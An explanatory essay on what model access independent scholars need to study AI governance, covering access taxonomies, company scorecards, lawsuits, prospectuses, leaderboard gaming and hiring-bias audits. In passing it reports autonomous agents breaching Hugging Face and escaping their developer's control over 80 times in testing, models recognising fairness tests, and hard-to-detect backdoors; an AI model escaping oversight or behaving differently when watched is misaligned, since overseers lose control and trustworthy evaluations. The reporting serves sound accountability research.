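# Do independent scholars need proprietary models or training data to study AI governance?

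## What counts as access, and which research might need it?

AI governance research studies how laws, standards, company policies and public institutions influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its scholars include lawyers, political scientists, philosophers and computer scientists. Some read statutes and company reports, while others experiment on AI models, the trained programs that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually keep them proprietary, meaning outsiders can use them only through a service that the company or a partner runs. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though their training data may stay secret. A fully open model also comes with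 its training data and training code.

Academics, nonprofit researchers and unaffiliated authors see less of a proprietary model than its developer's staff do. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have only a deployed system's replies to work from, while internal teams may see the model's internals and the process that produced it. Staff don't see everything either, since users run into behaviour that controlled tests may miss. How much this matters depends on the research question. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), published by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says that input and output data may be enough to find out whether an application has discriminated unlawfully. Commenters told the agency that judging the damage from malicious use of advanced AI may require much more access.

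### The parts of a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its weights, also called parameters, are numbers set during training that determine how it processes any input, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes anew for each input on the way to an output.

After each computation, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the scores are converted into probabilities, here called word probabilities. A sampling procedure then picks one token, and the process repeats for the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the procedure always picks the top-scoring token, while at higher settings the same question can produce different replies.

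Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, which changes its weights. Gradients, which are calculated during such training, show how each weight would have to change for the model to do better on a given objective. An API, or application programming interface, lets a researcher's own program send inputs to a model on the company's servers and collect the outputs. Bucknall and Trager (2023) point out in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that researchers can automate their use of an API, unlike a chat window, and that an API may also expose settings the chat window hides.

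### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box". One of its examples is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user's views, which illustrates all four kinds of access well.

Black-box access means being able only to send a model inputs and read its outputs. A researcher with this access can ask the same question twice, once as a self-described conservative and once as a self-described liberal, and compare the replies. If the replies lean toward the politics she stated, she has found a case of sycophancy. If they don't, she has some evidence about the questions she tried but little about any others.

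Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as word probabilities. Suppose a model replies "yes" to two users. The probabilities might show that "yes" was nearly certain for one user and only about 50% likely for the other. A black-box researcher could detect that difference only by repeating the same queries many times.

White-box access lets a researcher examine a model's weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues suggest training a small classifier to predict, from the activations alone, which political side the user had declared. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence against sycophancy about politics than sample replies would be, because the model does not seem to carry the information that sycophancy would depend on. Success is weaker evidence for sycophancy, because the model might carry the information without using it. Even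 a failure could mean only that the classifier was poor.

Outside-the-box access covers information about how a model was made and used, such as its training data, code, documentation, internal test results and deployment records. A researcher might use it to ask whose judgments went into the training examples. Casper and colleagues note that if the developer relied on an unrepresentative group, that can point to particular social biases in the model.

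Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds, not a level above them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has every weight but may know nothing about its training data. Even the entire training set is not enough to work out how the finished model behaves, because the same data can produce many different models depending on the architecture and the training procedure, as Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the benefit of adding access to the weights varies with the task.

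Papers also define the labels differently. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning at the white-box end of the scale. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Stephen Casper also co-wrote, lists fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box and treats fine-tuning as white-box only when it uses a custom objective. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the London defence think tank RUSI, includes training data and development documents in white-box access. There is still no shared operational definition of access, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. Readers of a study that reports "white-box access" should therefore check what the researchers could actually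 do, because the label alone does not show whether they saw any training data.

### The taxonomy of January 2026

Charnock and colleagues use a finer scheme, with three things a developer can give an outside evaluator: model access, model information, and time. Model access ranges from none before release to white-box access. Model information means non-public facts about the training data, the configuration of the deployed system, the developer's internal tests, and its safeguards. Time is measured in business days with the model.

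One reason to treat these kinds of access separately is that more of one does not reliably make up for less of another. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the full dataset. A team with only a few days can make little use of a large set of internal documents. However, word probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because they reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs for a reliable estimate.

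The authors combine these elements into three access levels, each including the one before it. They suggest that the levels match the three standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Model access | Model information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; versions from several points in training; a version without harmlessness training; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the system prompt (the deployed model's standing instructions); the developer's assertions about its own tests; a list of safeguards and figures on how the filters perform | At least 20 business days |
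| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; word probabilities; choice of sampling method; responses of the safety filters | Tool configurations and sampling settings; a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom objective; direct access to the safety filters | A breakdown of the datasets and how the developer curated them; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

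Actual access fell well short of this when Charnock and colleagues wrote. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They still thought the companies could provide AL2. They acknowledge that they relied on public information and that private arrangements may go further than they knew.

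Even AL1 gives a scholar far more access than a paid API account, which includes no early versions and no way to turn off the safety filters, and is available only once the product is on sale. The taxonomy classes this as "no external access before deployment", which is below its lowest level. Charnock and colleagues designed the taxonomy for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and mostly for tests before release. It therefore doesn't set a standard for governance research that a scholar with only an API account would fail to meet. A study of whether a company kept its public commitments, or of how a regulator ought to treat a product, needs evidence that the table doesn't cover, such as records of how people use a model after release and minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier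 LLMs* (2023) had already listed data on a model's impact from sources other than the developer among the requirements for outside scrutiny.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, also consider who receives access, and they advise treating the existing taxonomies as provisional. They worry that describing access as a "spectrum" can suggest that usefulness rises linearly with depth. That assumption would be an especially poor guide for governance research, since a historian of AI regulation, for example, gains nothing from access to a model's gradients.

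### What researchers use a model for

In the sycophancy study, the researcher wants to learn about the model itself. She could also treat its outputs as evidence about the company behind it. Services often bill by the token, and *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) sets out an audit to detect providers that inflate the count. By default, the audit uses 20 questions, each with a harmless addition that prompts a longer answer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests gateways, the intermediaries that pass a customer's queries on to a model, for signs that they have swapped in a different model from the one they advertise. Both audits are black-box, yet their conclusions concern a firm. Cen and Alur explain that black-box tests cannot establish a developer's intentions. The tests may show that a customer received the wrong model without showing whether the cause was fraud or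 a routing fault.

A model can also be a research tool. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited medical prediction models, some of which contained flaws that the researchers had planted. Astra could run code to query the audited model but, in the main condition, could not see its weights. The researchers needed some access to the clinical models as objects of study, but they needed Astra only as a working service, not its weights or training data. A tool's value to outsiders depends on how capable it is and whether they can use it. The essay *Model access for third-parties* warns of a growing gap between the models that laboratory employees can use and those available to everyone else.

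### Five kinds of claim

Bucknall and Trager surveyed the literature and interviewed AI researchers. They found that access needs vary greatly between areas of technical safety research, and that being able to sample from a model was enough for many evaluations at the time. Governance research is even broader, so it helps to sort it by the kind of claim a scholar wants to make. Questions about sycophancy can illustrate each kind.

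Normative and legal claims concern what ought to be the case or what the law requires, for example whether courts should treat a chatbot's flattery of a vulnerable user as a product defect. Scholars assess these claims using statutes, precedents and arguments. Claims about what a company published or promised also rest on documents. For example, a scholar can check whether a developer publicly committed to reducing sycophancy, and whether its system card (the report it issues on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) gives any results.

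To test a claim about a model's behaviour, such as whether it changes its answer when the user declares a political view, a researcher has to run the model or obtain records of others running it. Claims about a model's internals or its data concern why it behaves as it does. Testing whether its activations encode the user's politics requires white-box access, while testing whether its training examples rewarded agreement requires outside-the-box access to those examples.

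Claims about a company's conduct concern what people in it knew, decided and did, such as whether staff found out before release that a model flattered its users, and what their managers decided. This can be hard to establish from outside, as an older case from social media shows. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017 one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021.

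Most studies mix these kinds. One example concerns the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, by autonomous OpenAI agents. Goyal and colleagues state that the breach triggered no mandatory report under California's SB 53, because the law covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents". Anyone can check the definition in the statute, but whether the breach meets it also depends on what the agents did and what harm followed, and a legal scholar may have to get those facts from the company.

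### Answering a question and verifying an answer

Sometimes a scholar wants to check a developer's finding rather than produce a new one. Cen and Alur draw a parallel with fuel economy in the United States, where car makers test and disclose their own mileage figures and the Environmental Protection Agency audits them.

The two aims can need different access. Suppose a developer reports in a system card that the model gave sycophantic replies in 2 percent of test conversations. A scholar with access to a public API can test the model on conversations she writes herself, and she might find a rate of 6 percent. Her result tells us something about the model, but it doesn't refute the developer's figure, because her prompts, model version, sampling settings and scoring may all differ from the company's. To check the 2 percent figure, she would need the developer's test set and method and the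 same version of the model. Hurel and colleagues cite a similar distinction from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which lists confirming the soundness of a developer's evaluations separately from using independent methods to test its claims.

A developer may offer an assurance instead of records. Charnock and colleagues report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an attestation is useful context for an evaluator, but nobody outside the company can check it without the results themselves.

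If the developer cooperates, an auditor can verify a claim about a model with fewer evaluations than it would take to establish the claim independently. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) considers claims about the average of φ(x, M(x)), where x is a test input, M(x) is the model's output, and φ is a rule that returns 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The model's owner runs the many evaluations needed to support the claimed average, and the auditor checks a much smaller number. This works for statistical claims about a fixed model, but it doesn't test whether the rule is well chosen. If φ counts polite evasions as honest answers, the auditor will confirm a precise but misleading average.

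Researchers may also take part in a test without being able to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators are free to judge and report without undue influence from the developer or infrastructure supplier. It adds two conditions, that evaluators can run and repeat the tests and that they can sustain the work over time. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, staff of Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks, translated test data into Kiswahili and co-authored the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They say this division of work does not establish whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation by itself.

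## Which governance questions can be answered from public sources?

Research that uses only public documents is the easiest to repeat, because a critic can read the same documents. It also covers a large part of AI governance. Scholars can work out what a law requires, what a company has promised and roughly how much computing power the company has. They can sometimes learn what a company did in private if a lawsuit or share offering makes the records public.

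### Laws and institutions

Legal scholars work mostly with statutes, court decisions and each other's arguments. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt asks how the law should treat AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. He compares them with human agents, such as employees and brokers, who act on someone else's behalf. Economists have long studied the problems that arise when an agent knows more than the person they act for, and courts have developed duties such as loyalty to address those problems. Kolt concludes that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may work badly on software that acts very fast and makes decisions people can't interpret.

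Kolt's argument doesn't require access to model weights, and a critic could use legal sources alone to argue that his analogy with human agents fails. But his conclusion depends partly on the premise that people can't interpret AI agents' decisions, and research on the models themselves could change that. Legal analysis can do without privileged access only if the facts it assumes are public or undisputed.

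### Scoring company documents

Another method is to write a fixed list of questions and score every company's documents against it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average was 37 in the first edition (2023), 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies, so its average isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

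Effort affects the scores too. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the index team scored considerably higher. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and the index team suggests these companies want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade safety practices as well as disclosure. The Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from system cards, policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, with no fixed weights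 for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Anyone can regrade the companies, because the institute published its evidence sheets and the survey answers. But it kept the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see where the panel disagreed. Some indicators are debatable measures of safety. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now, which a careful developer might refuse to sign.

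The more serious problem is that the institute cannot independently verify companies' claims and, as it acknowledges, has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty telling poor practice from poor disclosure. It couldn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely publish that information.

System cards have the same limitation. Without the developer's test set and the model's replies, a reader can check whether a figure is consistent with the company's other documents, but not whether it is right. A company blog post that repeats the figure adds no evidence, because it comes from the same source. Companies also choose which tests to report.

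### Scoring a promise, step by step

This example shows how a scholar could score a single promise without overstating the evidence. Suppose a developer publishes a commitment that an outside organisation will test each frontier model before release, that the company will publish a summary of the results within 30 days of release, and that only staff who need the model's weights for their work will have access to them. The company releases a new model on 1 March.

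The scholar first saves a dated copy of the commitment, because companies revise their policies and she will score the company against the version in force on 1 March. She then splits the commitment into parts and, before looking for evidence, writes down what would show that the company had kept or broken each one. That way she can't adjust the standard to suit what she finds. On 1 April, after the deadline has passed, she records her results.

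| Part of the promise | What she finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Outside test before release | A report by a named testing organisation, which dates its work to February | Kept |
| Public summary within 30 days | Nothing on the company's website, in its system card or in archived copies of either | Broken |
| Restricted access to the weights | No public record either way | Not verifiable |

She found nothing for the second or third part, but she scored them differently. The company had promised to publish a summary, so if it had done so, she would almost certainly have found one. Restricting access to the weights leaves no public trace, so she would expect to find nothing whether or not the company did it.

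Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the difference precise. Suppose she starts with a 30 percent chance that the company broke each part. Suppose also that companies that restrict access publish proof of it only one time in five, and that companies that don't restrict it never publish such proof. She would then find nothing 80 percent of the time if the company had kept the promise and 100 percent of the time if it had broken it:

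P(broken | nothing found) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.35

Finding nothing has raised her estimate that the promise was broken from 30 to only 35 percent, which is far too little to conclude that it was. For the summary, suppose she would have only a 2 percent chance of missing it if it existed. Replacing 0.8 with 0.02 in the formula gives about 96 percent. She should still write to the company before publishing, in case she missed it.

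If the testing organisation hadn't published a report, she would have had to score the first part as not verifiable too, since a confidentiality agreement might have explained its silence. An index that gives zero points for every "not verifiable" measures disclosure. That is fine for a transparency index, but in a safety index it can make a secretive company look like a careless one.

Companies sometimes withdraw a promise before anyone can test it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement. A scholar can establish that a pledge changed by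 comparing two versions of the policy. To show that a company broke the old pledge, she would need evidence that it reached the threshold while the pledge was in force and carried on anyway, so she should record withdrawals separately from breaches.

### Lawsuits and share offerings

Companies sometimes have to disclose information they would not have volunteered. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July breach of Hugging Face. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

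The complaint also gives scholars new information about OpenAI. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state its agents had slipped out of its control more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (AFP, 2026) quotes Bonta's public statement, which called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number refers to cases that OpenAI itself reported, and nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

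A complaint presents one side's case, using material the state's lawyers chose. OpenAI's own report to the state, where it appears in the complaint, is fairly good evidence because the company had little reason to exaggerate its failures. Bonta's claim that the attack resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety is an inference the state still has to prove. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court had ruled on the allegations when the press reported the suit.

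The attorney general's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, using a power that scholars don't have. More records may become public if the case goes to trial, but a settlement before then would leave outsiders with little beyond the complaint. Legislative hearings can also put executives' answers on the public record, but legislators have to know what to ask.

Share offerings are a more predictable source. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a prospectus with audited accounts, and investors can sue it over material misstatements. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. It reported revenue of about $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Most of the loss was a non-cash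 accounting charge for a rise in the estimated value of debt that investors could convert into Anthropic shares. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts cash flow for the same six months at plus $3.9 billion.

Prospectuses also help answer questions about power within a company. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees help choose its board and are supposed to keep it to its mission. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Dependence on customers also matters. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. A researcher could not learn about the company's control or its customers from Claude's weights, even with complete access to them.

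The warnings in a prospectus are harder to interpret than its financial accounts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports more than 90 pages of risk factors, including catastrophic and existential risks. Mowshowitz read the same document and thought it understated the danger. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against later claims that they hid them, so the length of the list is poor evidence of what the company believes.

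### Physical and economic traces

Anthropic's prospectus also gives some indication of the scale of its computing. Hindustan Times reported that the company agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all of it. Most developers have not filed a prospectus, so researchers have to estimate their computing power in other ways.

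The research institute Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and much of the equipment that removes this heat is visible from above. A researcher can count the cooling units and estimate how much heat each one can remove, which gives a rough maximum for the site's power use. For example, 200 units that can each remove one megawatt of heat would put the maximum at about 200 megawatts. If each AI chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site could run about 100,000 chips.

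Such an estimate can be wrong because operators install spare cooling, some halls may still be empty, and different chips need different amounts of power. Images also can't show what the chips are doing, so the researcher may know that a company could train a very large model without knowing whether training has started. The images are still useful for governance because she can compare a company's announcement of a new site with what has been built there.

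Surveys can also answer questions about the use of AI. Through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American firms whether they use AI. A developer's records cover only its own customers, so a survey can be better evidence about the whole economy than privileged access to any one company. Anthropic's prospectus, for instance, states that more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought it at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, but this figure covers only very large firms, not a typical restaurant or builder.

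Survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. A firm whose staff write emails with a chatbot might answer "no" if the question is about AI in producing goods or services, and "yes" if it is about AI in any business activity. Researchers who want to measure a trend therefore need answers to the same question over time. The person who fills in the form may also not know what colleagues use.

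### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Online services can also provide evidence. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its rankings became an influential measure of which company had the best model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few developers could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish the score of only one.

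Singh and colleagues combined about 2 million of these contests, called battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the data was public, including the site's own releases and the history of its leaderboard. They also collected about 5,800 battles by crawling the site between January and March 2025. To identify an anonymous model, they asked it repeatedly who had made it. Models can answer this inconsistently, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have misattributed some. By this count, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. They found no private versions from academic labs.

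Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a skill value β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The site estimates β from a limited number of votes, so every estimate includes some luck. If a developer tests N versions and publishes the best result, the chosen version tends to have been lucky as well as good. On average, the highest of several varying estimates is higher than any one of them would be alone. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck explains the gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

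Singh and colleagues also found that developers got unequal amounts of data from Arena. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34 percent of battles, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3 percent. This matters because developers can train on the prompts they receive. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test made of similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the model improved little on other tasks.

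LMArena, the operator, disputed some of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected to the claim that open-source models made up only 8.8 percent of the leaderboard and put the share of open models at 40.9 percent. Much of this disagreement is about whether to count open-weight models. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9 percent of the data and open-weight models another 29.7 percent, for a total of 38.6 percent.

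The operator has a stronger case on the size of the advantage. One passage in the paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned rebuttal that appears to come from the operator, argues that the result depends almost entirely on how much the simulation lets the versions vary. Its own simulation of 50 identical submissions found negligible differences. That is a good objection to the 100-point figure, but it assumes identical versions, and a developer would normally test different ones.

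The operator also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that this misses the main point, that a company can test dozens of models and keep all but the best score secret. Even if the published score is accurate for the released model, a competitor who gets only one attempt is at a disadvantage.

The researchers therefore showed, without seeing any developer's internal records, that private testing took place. They couldn't measure how much Meta gained from it because they couldn't see the private versions' final scores. Several of them were not complete outsiders, because they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They learned about private testing while asking the organisers why Cohere's model appeared in so few battles. Cohere also contributed data from its own participation. But the count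 of 27 versions came from the crawled battles, which an unaffiliated researcher could also have collected.

### When the government keeps the text secret

Sometimes the missing document belongs to a government. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order allowing companies to voluntarily give the US government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Officials finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August and invited AI companies to a briefing, but didn't publish the text.

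Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the list of participants and the legal authority for the programme. The group sued on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In its complaint against the Office of the National Cyber Director (2026), it argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because new models were already going through the secret process and Congress had to decide by the end of September whether to renew related legal protections.

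The government first released 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) said revealed the framework only "very partly" in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it refused to release the rest. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account of the government's letter by the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that officials withheld 30 records in full, including a seven-page document from 31 July called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, and noted that the government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The framework was still secret in early November.

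There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A description of how officials test a model for hacking ability might help an attacker, and developers who know the exact test questions could train their models to pass them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should keep secret any details that could help attackers. But it argues that there is no reason to hide the definition of a "covered model" or the general criteria, and that independent scholars can't verify a process whose evaluators and standards they don't know. Secrecy also invites suspicion that companies pass because of their political connections. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies the White House didn't brief would struggle to decide whether to take part.

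The objections seem stronger for the definitions and criteria than for the test questions. A scholar has to read the review's criteria to know whether it is stricter than Europe's rules, and access to a frontier model would not help her.

A scholar can still study the government's refusal to release the framework. The government cited three exemptions in the Act, which cover classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged communications within the government. American courts have generally not let agencies use the third exemption to withhold policies they have adopted and apply, so a legal scholar could argue that it shouldn't cover a finished framework. The claim that the text is classified would be much harder to challenge from outside.

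## What can be tested with public services and open-weight models?

A scholar can usually buy access to a deployed model and test its behavior herself. With an ordinary API account, she can find out whether the model treats two groups of people differently, how often it gives wrong legal advice, or whether it flatters users. Such tests can be cheap, but their results are easy to misread, and on some topics she risks losing her account.

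### Designing and sizing a test

A scholar first needs a claim she can measure, such as "Given this instruction and these applications, the model recommends fewer women than men for a loan." "The model is biased against women" is too vague because it doesn't specify what to count. She then writes inputs that differ only in the thing she is studying. For example, she might send each loan application twice, changing only the applicant's name. She writes down her main comparison before she collects any replies.

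Suppose the model approves 50 percent of the applications from group A and 40 percent of those from group B. Some or all of that gap could be luck. The standard error (SE) measures how much the gap would typically vary if she repeated the test with new applications:

SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

Here p is a group's approval rate and n is the number of queries for that group. With 100 queries per group, this gives

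SE = √( 0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100 ) = √0.0049 = 0.07

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −0.04 to 0.24, which includes zero. If the model treated the groups alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15 percent of the time. With 1,000 queries per group and the same gap, the standard error falls to about 0.022 and the interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.14, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

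Ten times as many queries reduced the error only about threefold, so detecting small gaps requires very large samples. An 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 2 percentage points would require nearly 10,000 queries per group.

The formula also assumes that the queries are independent, so she can't just submit one application a thousand times. At temperature zero, the model would give nearly the same reply every time. At a higher temperature, she would learn a lot, but only about that application. She needs many different applications, and should repeat each one only to measure how much the replies vary. She should also save every raw reply with the date, settings, instructions, service and exact model version.

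### Two audits of hiring decisions

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models the way economists have long tested employers, by sending out fictitious CVs under different names. They created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real American job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs at temperature zero.

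Only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers reveal a preference. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black candidate did in 443:

gap = (953 − 443)/24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

SE ≈ √(953 + 443)/24,024 ≈ 0.16 percentage points

Pairing makes the test much more precise because differences between jobs and qualifications cancel out. If the model's answer had been yes for about half of all candidates, two unpaired groups of the same size would have had a standard error of about 0.46 points.

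GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large American firms. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train their models reversed the bias. They may be right, but a single 2023 model is weak evidence for a trend across generations, and researchers can't determine the cause from replies alone.

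In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates side by side. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The two audits share only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by about 1 point in Gao and colleagues' test. A gap of that size in one model would change the five-model average by only about 0.2 points, so the audits don't contradict each other.

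A result of "no difference" can mean that the test was too weak. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They recovered 0.48 of a planted disparity of 0.5, but couldn't distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. Their test could therefore have missed small biases.

The researchers also found that candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, which was at least comparable to the largest demographic effect they measured there. Rewording the instructions seemed to reverse a racial gap, with a raw difference of 0.32 rating points, but the Black and White names had appeared on different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

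Models can also recognise that they are being tested. When the four candidates in a ranking had identical applications, the models always ranked them as tied. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. When the applications varied in quality, they gave that description only 2 percent of the time. A scholar who uses obvious tests may therefore not learn how the model behaves in other situations.

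Audit results can also change when prompts include realistic detail. *AgentFairBench* (Morla and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias reduced hiring disparities in bare prompts but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic context. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research similarly warned that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the settings tested. The safest conclusion from an audit covers only the model, instructions and format tested.

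### When the model changes

The model behind a public service may change from one month to the next. Companies often sell access under an alias, a general name that they can point at newer versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A scholar should therefore request a snapshot, a fixed version with its own identifier, whenever she can. All nine developers in the study offered versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently pointed to.

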